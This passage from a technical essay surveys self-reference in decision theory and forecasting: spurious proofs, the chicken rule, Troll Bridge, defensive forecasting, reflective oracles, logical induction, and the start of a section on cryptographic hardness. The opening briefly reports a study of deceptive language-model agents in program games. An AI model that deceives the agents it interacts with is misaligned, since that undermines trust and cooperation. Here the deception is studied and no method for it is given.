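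The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move. The agents still responded to each other. A language model judge classified only 9.9% of later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But the agents adapted mostly between stages, when they wrote new code, and their programs relied mainly on the history of play.

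The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When a simulation tested which types would spread, both the deceptive and the non-deceptive agents could take over a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximized their payoff displaced both other types.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* replaces the programs with strategies written in ordinary prose. One player must either split 60 units equally or keep them all, and a language model works out which from both players' strategies. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, scored highest of the nine strategies. The two unconditional strategies, always sharing and always taking, came last. Two other language models, given the same pairs, reached the same decision as the first in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

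When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule allows both players to share or both to take. Löb's theorem leaves only cooperation for two FairBots, although they seem to face the same choice. For Mirror, the language model acting as judge picks sharing. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* attributes this result to the judge's disposition, so a judge with a different disposition could produce mutual taking from the same two strategies.

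Neither study used proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did no formal verification, and they leave open whether code written by language models can meet machine-checked safety standards. In the Lean formalization, language models did write proofs about programs like DUPOC, but the matches were chosen in advance, and the models did not have to find a proof about an unfamiliar opponent in order to choose a move.

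## Using a contradiction to keep an agent from misjudging its own options

Two FairBots cooperate because a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof can lead an agent to pick the worse of two options.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It has its own source code and the rules of the situation, and it decides by searching for proofs of what each action would yield. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example of such an agent, where A is the bill it takes and U is the number of dollars it gets.

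```
search for proofs of sentences of the form
    "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
if the search finds one with x > y, take the five
otherwise, take the ten
```

U always equals A, so one would expect the search to find nothing with x > y and the agent to take the ten. But let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
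2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent does not take the ten, and an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.
5. The agent finds a proof of this kind and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but it assigns the ten a low value only because the agent does not take the ten. Thinking longer does not help the agent, because the conclusion is true.

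*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses P having a proof with the agent's search finding one. The objection is fair for a short search, but Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem answers it for a long one. If the agent checks all proofs of up to k characters, then for large enough k there is a proof of P within that limit.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the five on finding a proof and the ten by default. A more natural agent would work out a payoff for each action and take the better one. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that whether such an agent goes wrong depends on the order of its search. The paper's agent has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that always correctly determines whether a sentence has a proof. For each action, the agent tests possible payoffs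 in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves.

Suppose the agent tests $5 first as the payoff for taking the five, and $0 first as the payoff for taking the ten. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, it would also prove "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0", since a false assumption implies anything. The agent would then record $5 for the five and $0 for the ten, and so take the five. A proof that the agent does not take the ten would therefore make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem PA has such a proof.

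Looking for short proofs first does not reliably fix the problem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing this, adds a long computation that runs before the agent receives its $10. The genuine proof that taking the $10 is better must now work through this computation, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay about as short as before.

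Probabilities alone don't solve the problem either. An agent that is certain it will not take the ten cannot calculate its expected payoff given that it does, because the calculation divides zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Because a damaged agent can expect other trouble, the agent always goes left.

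### The chicken rule

In April 2011, Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy in discussions of updateless decision theory (UDT): "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Wei Dai had introduced UDT in 2009 for situations where the outcome depends on what an agent's algorithm decides, for example because somebody has predicted the decision. In December 2011, Slepnev (2011) built Nesov's rule into a complete decision algorithm in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. For a formal system S, the algorithm works as follows.

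1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that S proves the action would yield. If some action has no provable payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev called the first step "playing chicken with the universe," and it became known as the chicken rule. The five-and-ten problem shows how it works.

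1. Suppose S proved that the agent does not take the ten. The agent would then take the ten, or else the five if it had first found a proof that it does not take the five. Either way, it would do something that S had proved it does not do.
2. A sound system proves nothing false. So if S is sound, it has no proof that the agent avoids either bill.
3. S can prove "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10" from the rules of the situation alone.
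4. If S also proved "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0", the two sentences together would imply that the agent does not take the ten. Line 2 rules this out.
5. The same goes for the five, so the correct payoffs are the only ones S can prove, and the agent takes the ten.

With a sound system, the agent never has occasion to use the first step of its algorithm. Having it in the code is enough.

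Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem. One box always holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. The same argument shows that Slepnev's agent takes only the second box and gets the $1,000,000.

### A diagonal argument as a design rule

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) calls the rule a "diagonal step" and derives it from the halting problem. The agent does the opposite of what its formal system predicts, just as the program in the halting proof does the opposite of what H, the supposed halting decider, predicts. H has to give an answer, but a formal system can leave a sentence undecided, so a sound system contains no proof of which bill the agent takes.

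The agent still needs to prove statements about its actions. Nesov argues that there should be no proof that the agent cooperates, though there may be a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. The agent can then compare its options without first learning which one it will choose.

This is reuse as construction. The step that rules out H also keeps the agent from misjudging its options, the halting theorem remains true, and an agent that takes the ten is plainly better than one that takes the five. The halting oracle complicates the second test, though. An agent with an oracle falls outside the theorem's premises, since no program can do what the oracle does. The rule has to work for an ordinary program to count as reuse without reservation.

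Nesov's version limits the length of the proofs the agent searches. Suppose the honest proofs of what each action yields have at most L characters. A spurious proof about the ten of at most L characters could be combined with the honest one to prove, in slightly more than 2L characters, that the agent does not take the ten. So the agent first checks all proofs up to a limit a little above 2L, and takes any action that one of them proves it will not take. If the proof system is sound, the agent finds no such proof, so no spurious proof of L characters or fewer exists. The agent then finds the honest proofs and acts on them.

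The designer has to know L in advance. If the honest proofs are longer than expected, the guarantee no longer holds, because a proof that joins an honest proof to a spurious one may exceed the limit of the first check. A reader of Nesov's post pointed out that the limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen the proofs about the agent. Nesov agreed. This does not happen in Newcomb's problem, where the honest proofs depend only on the rules of the situation.

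The guarantee also depends on S being sound, which the agent cannot prove. Slepnev first wrote that a proof ruling out an action would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. By Gödel's second theorem, S cannot prove that no such proof exists, because that would imply that S is consistent. As with FairBot, the code works even if the agent cannot prove that it does.

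Benson-Tilsen found that, for agents of the kind in his model, if the designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, the only search order that guarantees the best result is to test the highest possible payoff first for every action. This amounts to playing chicken because, if PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, an agent that settles ties in favour of the ten would conclude that taking it yields the top payoff, and would take it.

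He is not happy with the result. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also works poorly with probabilities. If an agent takes any action to which it assigns probability 0, it may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction.

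### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule can itself lead to a misleading proof. Sam Eisenstat found the example, and *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) tells it as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, the troll does so exactly when PA is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
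|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | 10 | −10 |
| Agent wades through the stream | 0 | 0 |

The agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise takes the stream. The chicken rule is built in, because if PA proved that the agent does not cross, it would also prove "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", and the agent would cross.

Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can carry out the following argument.

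| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C has a proof, and the agent crosses | Assumptions |
| 2 | PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" | The agent crosses only if there is such a proof |
| 3 | PA proves that the agent does not cross | C and line 2 give different payoffs for crossing |
| 4 | PA proves that the agent crosses | PA can verify the proof in line 2 and knows the agent's code |
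| 5 | PA is inconsistent | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | The agent gets −10 | The troll's rule |
| 7 | □C → C | Lines 1 to 6 |
| 8 | C | **Löb's theorem**, applied to line 7 |

The agent therefore concludes that the bridge would blow up, and takes the stream. (Demski's original wording applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general, as a reader noticed. Here, line 7 has already absorbed that assumption into C.)

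Demski accepts the agent's decision, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode looks wrong, because the agent has no evidence against PA. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat traces the error to line 2, which reasons backwards from the action to the proof search that caused it. That reasoning is logically valid, but people don't ordinarily use it to work out what would happen if they did something.

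Eisenstat devised the problem to refute Garrabrant's conjecture that the length of proofs could be used to tell real consequences from spurious ones. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters, any proof that crossing ends well is longer than n. The proof that crossing ends badly grows only in proportion to log n, so the shorter proof leads to the wrong answer.

### Weighing the risk

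Crossing seems worth the risk for an agent that uses probabilities and thinks PA is very probably consistent. Demski considers an agent that gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes, takes any action that has probability 0, and otherwise maximizes its expected payoff. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that crossing had probability 0.

Suppose again that C has a proof and that the agent crosses. The agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so only the chicken rule can have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again yields C, and the agent stays off the bridge. It would do so even if the payoffs were −0.000001 for an explosion and 10 for a safe crossing. This failure is much more serious than the first, because the agent passes up a good bet because of a proof that depends on the agent's own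 refusal to cross.

An agent that learns from experience can still misjudge actions it doesn't take. Suppose it takes its probabilities from a market in bets on mathematical sentences. Traders can bet freely on what an untaken action would yield, because those bets are never settled. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes epsilon-exploration as an attempted fix for such agents. Under epsilon-exploration, which Demski and Garrabrant also discuss, an agent occasionally takes a random action so that no action goes untried. This plays the same role for experience as the chicken rule does for proofs.

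But crossing at random also counts as crossing for a dumb reason, so the troll can punish it too, and a version of the Löbian proof still works. According to Demski, a market-based agent might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. He does not give the derivation for this case. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning will keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that crossing is worthwhile.

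### Is the agent wrong?

Several readers of Demski's post defended the agent or looked for a way across. One of them, Gurkenglas, thought the reasoning was sane when put in plain words: if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, so it should not cross. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players sacrifice their queens, that a poor player would bungle the follow-up, and that the sacrifice is therefore a mistake. After a long exchange, Demski granted that the agent that relies on proofs might be reasoning sanely. He still thought the probabilistic agent's reasoning was circular, since that agent could have taken the risk and has no independent reason to think that crossing is dumb. That seems right,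 so the probabilistic version is the one that counts against the chicken rule.

Another reader, Stuart, noted that the proof fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proof. Demski replied that the troll could then also blow up the bridge whenever the agent falls back on its default, though he had not checked that variant in detail. This saves the argument, but the troll has to be tailored to each agent.

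Andrew Sauer suggested that an agent unsure of its own logic would estimate a 99% chance of safety and cross. Demski replied that such an agent still believes a proof once it sees one. A later commenter objected that the proof assumes the agent will see it, and a limited reasoner may not. Demski expects Critch's bounded theorem to cover this case, given some assumptions about how the agent searches. Another proposal was for the agent to stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. But the proof is short, so an agent that stops early enough to miss it may not have thought long enough to form sensible beliefs about anything else.

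Demski does not expect real systems to meet many trolls. He and Garrabrant treat the five-and-ten problem similarly, as a sign that nobody has a good formal account of what it means to consider an action one will not take. Without such an account, Demski sees a problem with either keeping or dropping the chicken rule. Keeping it makes Troll Bridge possible, but dropping it would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are far more common.

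## Replacing contradictions with probabilities that are fixed points

The chicken rule makes an agent do the opposite of what its formal system predicts, as if the weather did the opposite of every forecast.

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. If the forecaster uses a deterministic method, an adversary who can work out each forecast in advance can ruin the calibration by making it rain on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) recounts that David Oakes and Philip Dawid published different proofs in 1985 that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes.

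The adversary uses a diagonal argument by applying the forecaster's method to the current situation and changing the result. If the only possible forecasts were 0 and 1, the change would map p to 1 − p, which has no fixed point on those two values. Allowing forecasts in between gives the map a fixed point at ½.

Allowing probabilities is not enough to defeat Dawid's adversary, however, because its rule is discontinuous at ½. It sends every forecast below ½ to 1 and every forecast of ½ or more to 0.

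| Rule for the chance of rain, given forecast p | Fixed point among 0 and 1 | Fixed point between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | None | ½ |
| 1 if p is below ½, otherwise 0 | None | None |
| 1 below ½, 0 above ½, any value at ½ | None | ½ |

Two theorems of topology cover the cases with a fixed point. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from the interval to itself has a fixed point, and so does every continuous map from a cube of any dimension to itself. Kakutani's theorem extends this to rules that allow a range of outputs for some inputs, like the rule in the last row. Smoothing out the jump in the middle row's rule, or filling it in, gives a rule with a fixed point.

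### Forecasters that stay calibrated

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can stay calibrated even if an adversary chooses the weather. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and the probabilities it uses, but must choose the weather without seeing which forecast the forecaster draws.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof found in 1995. A forecaster who knew the adversary's strategy could calculate the chance of rain each day and announce it, suitably rounded, so every strategy of the adversary has a good reply. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a single randomized strategy therefore does well against every adversary. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

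A forecaster facing Dawid's adversary can choose at random between a forecast just below ½ and one just above it. The adversary cannot make the weather depend on which of the two comes up.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, avoid randomization by smoothing the test instead. They imagine a Skeptic who bets against the forecasts. Each day, before the forecast, the Skeptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. If it rains, the Skeptic gains S(p) × (1 − p), and if it stays dry, the Skeptic loses S(p) × p. A negative stake is a bet against rain. If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent the Skeptic from gaining:

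- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0.

A continuous function that is neither positive everywhere nor negative everywhere must be zero somewhere, so one of the three cases always applies. The resulting forecast is a fixed point of the map that takes p to p + S(p), with the result cut off at 0 and 1.

To obtain calibrated forecasts, one chooses a Skeptic who would get rich if the forecasts were badly calibrated. Since this Skeptic never gains anything, the forecasts are calibrated. The same approach turns any other law of probability that can be expressed as a continuous betting strategy into a forecasting method. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Leonid Levin with essentially introducing the continuous method, which others later rediscovered. *Predictions as statements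 and decisions* presents a lemma of Takemura's that extends the method from rain to much more general sets of outcomes.

If Dawid's adversary plays against this method, the forecasts approach ½. It still rains on every day with a forecast of 0.4999 and on no day with a forecast of 0.5001, so the theorem of Oakes and Dawid still holds. But neither a continuous test nor an observer who reads the forecasts with limited precision can separate these days sharply enough to detect the miscalibration. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) likewise distinguishes strict calibration, which requires randomization and the minimax theorem, from continuous calibration, which needs only a fixed point.

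These forecasts take little computation. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, find the zero of S by repeatedly halving the interval, so 20 evaluations locate it to within a millionth. Vovk and colleagues used ten halvings in their trial, on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. Their forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, whereas a running average would still have been about 25% when the zeros ended.

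The guarantee requires no insight into the weather. Perdomo and Recht show that if the average forecast only has to match the overall frequency of rain, the method predicts that each day will repeat the day before. After T days, its average forecast is within 1/T of the observed frequency for any sequence of wet and dry days. Calibration is a stricter requirement, but a forecaster can meet it while ignoring useful information, such as today's air pressure. Vovk and colleagues therefore let the Skeptic's bets depend on that information too.

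The method also works for advice that depends on the forecast. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, considers experts whose advice is a continuous function of the forecaster's prediction. The forecaster can still do nearly as well as the best of them.

### A probabilistic version of truth

By Tarski's theorem, PA cannot express truth for its own sentences. In 2013, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a language can almost describe its own truth if it uses probabilities. MIRI's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

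They add a symbol P to the language of arithmetic and try to assign a probability to every sentence of the enlarged language. The probabilities must be coherent, which means, among other things, that theorems get probability 1 and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. They must also satisfy a reflection principle: if the probability of A lies strictly between a and b, then the sentence "P(A) lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1.

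Now let G be a liar-like sentence, equivalent to "P(G) < ½".

1. If P(G) were below ½, then by reflection "P(G) < ½" would have probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1.
2. If P(G) were above ½, then "P(G) > ½" would have probability 1, so P(G) would be 0.
3. So P(G) is exactly ½.

Viewed from outside the system, G is false because its probability is not below ½. The system cannot conclude this because the reflection principle covers only intervals with some width. It assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not to the statement that P(G) equals ½. If it assigned probability 1 to the exact value, that would refute G and make P(G) equal 0.

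Each coherent assignment P has a corresponding set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every interval statement true of P. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that some P belongs to its own set, which means that it gives probability 1 to every interval statement true of itself.

But the theorem gives no way to compute it, and no program can, even roughly. Suppose a program estimated every sentence's probability to within 0.4. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "the program's estimate for D is below ½". If the estimate is below ½, the calculation can be checked in PA, so PA proves D and D has probability 1. Otherwise PA refutes D, which then has probability 0. In both cases the estimate is off by at least ½. Dawid's adversary uses the same construction against the forecaster.

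*How to express self-referential probability* takes a different approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It leaves some questions about probability open, so for some sentences neither "the probability is above 0" nor "the probability is below 1" holds.

### Reflective oracles

Programs that predict one another face a similar difficulty. In matching pennies, one player wants the moves to match and the other wants them to differ. Two deterministic programs that predicted each other perfectly could not settle on any pair of moves, because the one due to lose would always switch. A halting oracle does not help, since it determines whether ordinary programs halt, but not whether programs that use the oracle do.

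*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs that can themselves call the oracle. A question consists of a program M, which may flip coins, and a probability p. The oracle answers 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities. This is the last row of the table of rules again, with the jump filled in.

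A program could try to defeat the oracle by asking whether the program will return 1 with probability above ½, then returning the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above ½, the oracle would always answer 1, which would make 1 − x equal to 0. If 1 − x were below ½, the oracle would always answer 0, which would make 1 − x equal to 1. The only consistent value is x = ½.

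In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each use the oracle to find out which move has the higher expected payoff. Ann wins if the coins match, and a win is worth 1. Let a and b be the probabilities that Ann and Bob play heads.

1. Heads gives Ann an expected payoff of b, and tails gives her 1 − b. The oracle only answers questions about programs that return 0 or 1, so Ann's program describes one that returns 1 with probability ½ × (b − (1 − b) + 1), which equals b. It asks whether this is above ½, and plays heads if the answer is 1.
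2. By the same calculation, Bob's program asks whether 1 − a is above ½.
3. If b were above ½, Ann would always play heads, so Bob would always play tails and b would be 0.
4. If b were below ½, Ann would always play tails, so Bob would always play heads and b would be 1.
5. So b = ½. If a were anything other than ½, Bob would always make the same move, so a = ½ too.

Each program calls the oracle once instead of running the other, so there is no infinite loop. The players randomize because the oracle does, and they end up at the game's only Nash equilibrium.

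Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so these players defect. Like FairBot, they can reason about each other's source code, but each compares its own moves while holding the other player's behaviour fixed.

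The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem. No program can compute a full reflective oracle, but Fallenstein and colleagues also give a constructive method for a finite set of questions whose programs refer only to one another and make a limited number of calls. They translate the questions into a game, and any equilibrium of the game supplies the oracle's answers.

### Learning to predict other learners

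The matching-pennies players have each other's source code, but in most games people have to learn how others play. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule, and always choose the response they believe is best. They proved that such players eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

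The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class. If all players expect the others to use some computable strategy, their best responses are generally not computable, so they use strategies that none of them considered possible.

A small class of strategies can contain the best responses to beliefs about its own members. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) recall an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. For each day t, the class contains the strategy that cooperates until day t, or until anyone defects if that happens sooner, and then always defects.

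Wyeth and colleagues build a large class from every strategy that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. One obstacle is that a program that runs forever leaves a blank, as in the table of programs and inputs. The reflective oracle replaces each blank with probabilities for the possible moves, so every program defines a complete strategy. A weighted mixture of all these strategies is then also in the class, and a player can use it as a starting belief. The best response is in the class too, because a player can find it by asking the oracle to compare moves, as Ann and Bob do.

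Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore applies. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up playing heads and tails about equally often and unpredictably. This is surprising because a player who maximizes expected payoff never does better by randomizing.

If the players do not know the rules of the game either, they may never learn them, because exploring can look too dangerous. In this case, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which each player regularly draws one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. With this method, for any computable game and any margin ε, the probability that each player is within ε of the best response approaches 1.

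Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published an earlier version in 2016. According to the 2025 paper, that version focused on unknown games and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. The 2016 version did show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and the 2025 results rely on this. A program can produce better and better approximations to a limit-computable quantity, but there may be no way to tell when an approximation is good enough.

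Several theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. One, by John Nachbar, assumes among other things that for every randomized strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomized strategy plays with more than some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that their class violates this assumption. They list the programs as T₁, T₂ and so on, and consider the strategy that on day t asks the oracle what Tₜ would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is some Tₜ, and on day t it makes a move that the new strategy plays with probability 0.

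Another theorem, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, concerns games with a small random real number added to each payoff. Two moves then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomize. The class of games in the 2025 paper does not allow such changes to the payoffs.

The most doubtful assumption is that all players use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify in general. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

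### Logical induction

Beliefs about mathematics raise the problems of self-reference and limited time. The usual argument for the laws of probability is about betting. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is false. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whether or not A is true. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used it to argue that rational beliefs must be coherent.

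Coherence is too strong a requirement for mathematics, because anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would also have to be certain of every theorem that follows from their axioms, including ones that nobody has proved yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore weakens the requirement. It treats probabilities as prices in a market that opens once a day, while a theorem prover slowly produces proofs. A trader is a program that computes its trades for day n in time polynomial in n. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

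A market that paid out only when somebody proved a sentence would estimate provability instead of truth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's holdings in every combination of truth values that is consistent with the proofs so far. A ticket for A and a ticket for "not A" are together worth $1 in every such combination, even if nobody ever proves either sentence.

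Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor by putting the traders inside the algorithm.

1. The algorithm lists all the permitted traders. On day n, it uses the first n.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a version that can never lose more than b dollars.
3. It combines all the versions into one trading firm. Version b of trader number k gets weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which keeps the firm's total possible loss finite.
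4. It looks for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The firm gains less than $1 over all the days. No single trader can make unlimited profits, because the firm includes each trader with a fixed weight and would then make unlimited profits too.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the prices in step 4 exist. They are a fixed point of a map that raises a sentence's price when the firm would buy it and lowers the price when the firm would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. This is the map behind defensive forecasting, with one dimension for each sentence. For the theorem to apply, trades must vary continuously with prices. If a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at any other price, as Dawid's adversary does in effect, there would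 be no fixed point.

The prices also stay sensible for sentences about the prices themselves. For each day n, there is a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences approach 80 cents as n grows. The prices get so close that no permitted trader can reliably tell which side of 80 cents they will fall on.

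Gödel's limits still apply. If PA is consistent, a logical inductor for PA learns to expect that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, for any computable function f. But the probability it gives to PA's consistency as a whole settles strictly between 0 and 1. It also learns to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, it now gives that sentence a probability of at least about p. An agent that relies on proofs in PA cannot, in general, trust its own proofs in this way. The inductor's trust is approximate and holds only in the long run, and the threshold p has to be slightly blurred because a sharp threshold would fail for liar-like sentences.

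Unlike the probabilistic truth predicate and the reflective oracle, each day's prices are computable. The algorithm finds them by trying all possible lists of rational prices, which Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge is impractical. No computable bound exists on how long the prices of theorems take to get close to $1, because such a bound would let us decide which sentences are provable. The definition concerns only the long run, so a logical inductor remains one even if someone replaces its prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones.

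### Reuse or escape

The probabilistic answers to self-reference count as escapes under the second test for reuse. Calibrated forecasting requires either dropping the sharp tests or keeping the final forecast from the adversary. The probabilistic truth predicate gives up exact statements about its own values, and reflective oracles give up deterministic answers. The solution to the grain-of-truth problem drops Nachbar's assumption about deterministic strategies.

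These constructions differ from an escape like Ben-Or's consensus protocol, which doesn't use the argument about the two messages. Here the researchers keep the self-referential loop that produced the contradiction and solve it as an equation. The solution is also informative, since it gives the equilibrium of matching pennies and the right price for the 80-cent sentence. In terms of Lawvere's theorem, the researchers have enlarged the set of possible entries so that the map that had no fixed point now has one. But the constructions pass the first test only in part. The equation comes from the impossibility proofs, but the solution comes from the theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani, which those proofs don't use.

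The betting argument is more clearly reused, as a component. Some bettor can still profit from any incoherent set of prices. A logical inductor's prices on a given day may well be incoherent, and a trader with unlimited computing power could exploit them. The algorithm contains the traders who can find such opportunities quickly, and sets its prices so that they cannot keep profiting. Garrabrant and colleagues then use the argument in its original direction to prove that the prices become coherent in the limit, because otherwise one of those traders would make unlimited profits.

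## Computational hardness as the basis of cryptography

A logical inductor's prices are safe only from traders with limited computing time. Most cryptography is secure in the same way, because an adversary could in principle work out the secret but would need far too long.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper reads every message between them. In a small example, Alice and Bob use a public prime, p = 23, and a public base, g = 5, and keep only the remainder on division by 23 after each calculation.

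1. Alice picks the secret number 6. She calculates 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves the remainder 8, and sends 8 to Bob.
2. Bob picks the secret number 15. He calculates 5¹⁵, which leaves 19, and sends 19 to Alice.
3. Alice raises Bob's 19 to the 6th power and gets 2.
4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the 15th power and also gets 2.

They reach the same key because each calculated 5 to the power 6 × 15. The eavesdropper, Eve, sees 23, 5, 8 and 19. To find Alice's secret, she has to work out which power of 5 leaves the remainder 8 when divided by 23, a problem known as the discrete logarithm. Here she needs only six tries, since the successive powers leave 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8.

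With a prime of 2,048 bits, Alice still needs only about 4,000 multiplications, because she can reach a high power by repeated squaring. The best published attack on an ordinary computer is usually estimated to take about 2¹¹² steps. A billion computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would take about 165 million years.

Eve needs only the key, not either secret number. A fast method for discrete logarithms would give her the key, but nobody has proved in general that she needs such a method. If she can alter messages as well as read them, she can pose as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob, so in practice the two must sign what they send.

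### One-way functions and reductions

Raising 5 to a secret power is a candidate for a one-way function, one that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Formally, a function f is one-way if a program can compute f(x) in polynomial time, but any polynomial-time program given f(x) for a random n-bit string x has only a negligible chance of returning an input that f maps to the same value. "Negligible" means that for every constant c, the chance is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

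A security proof for a cryptographic system is usually a reduction, which turns any attack on the system into an algorithm for a problem believed to be hard.

Leslie Lamport's signature scheme from the 1970s is simple enough to show this in full. To prepare to sign one bit, Alice picks two random strings, x₀ and x₁, keeps them secret, and publishes f(x₀) and f(x₁). She signs a 0 by revealing x₀ and a 1 by revealing x₁, and anyone can apply f to check the signature. A forger who has seen her sign one bit wants to sign the other.

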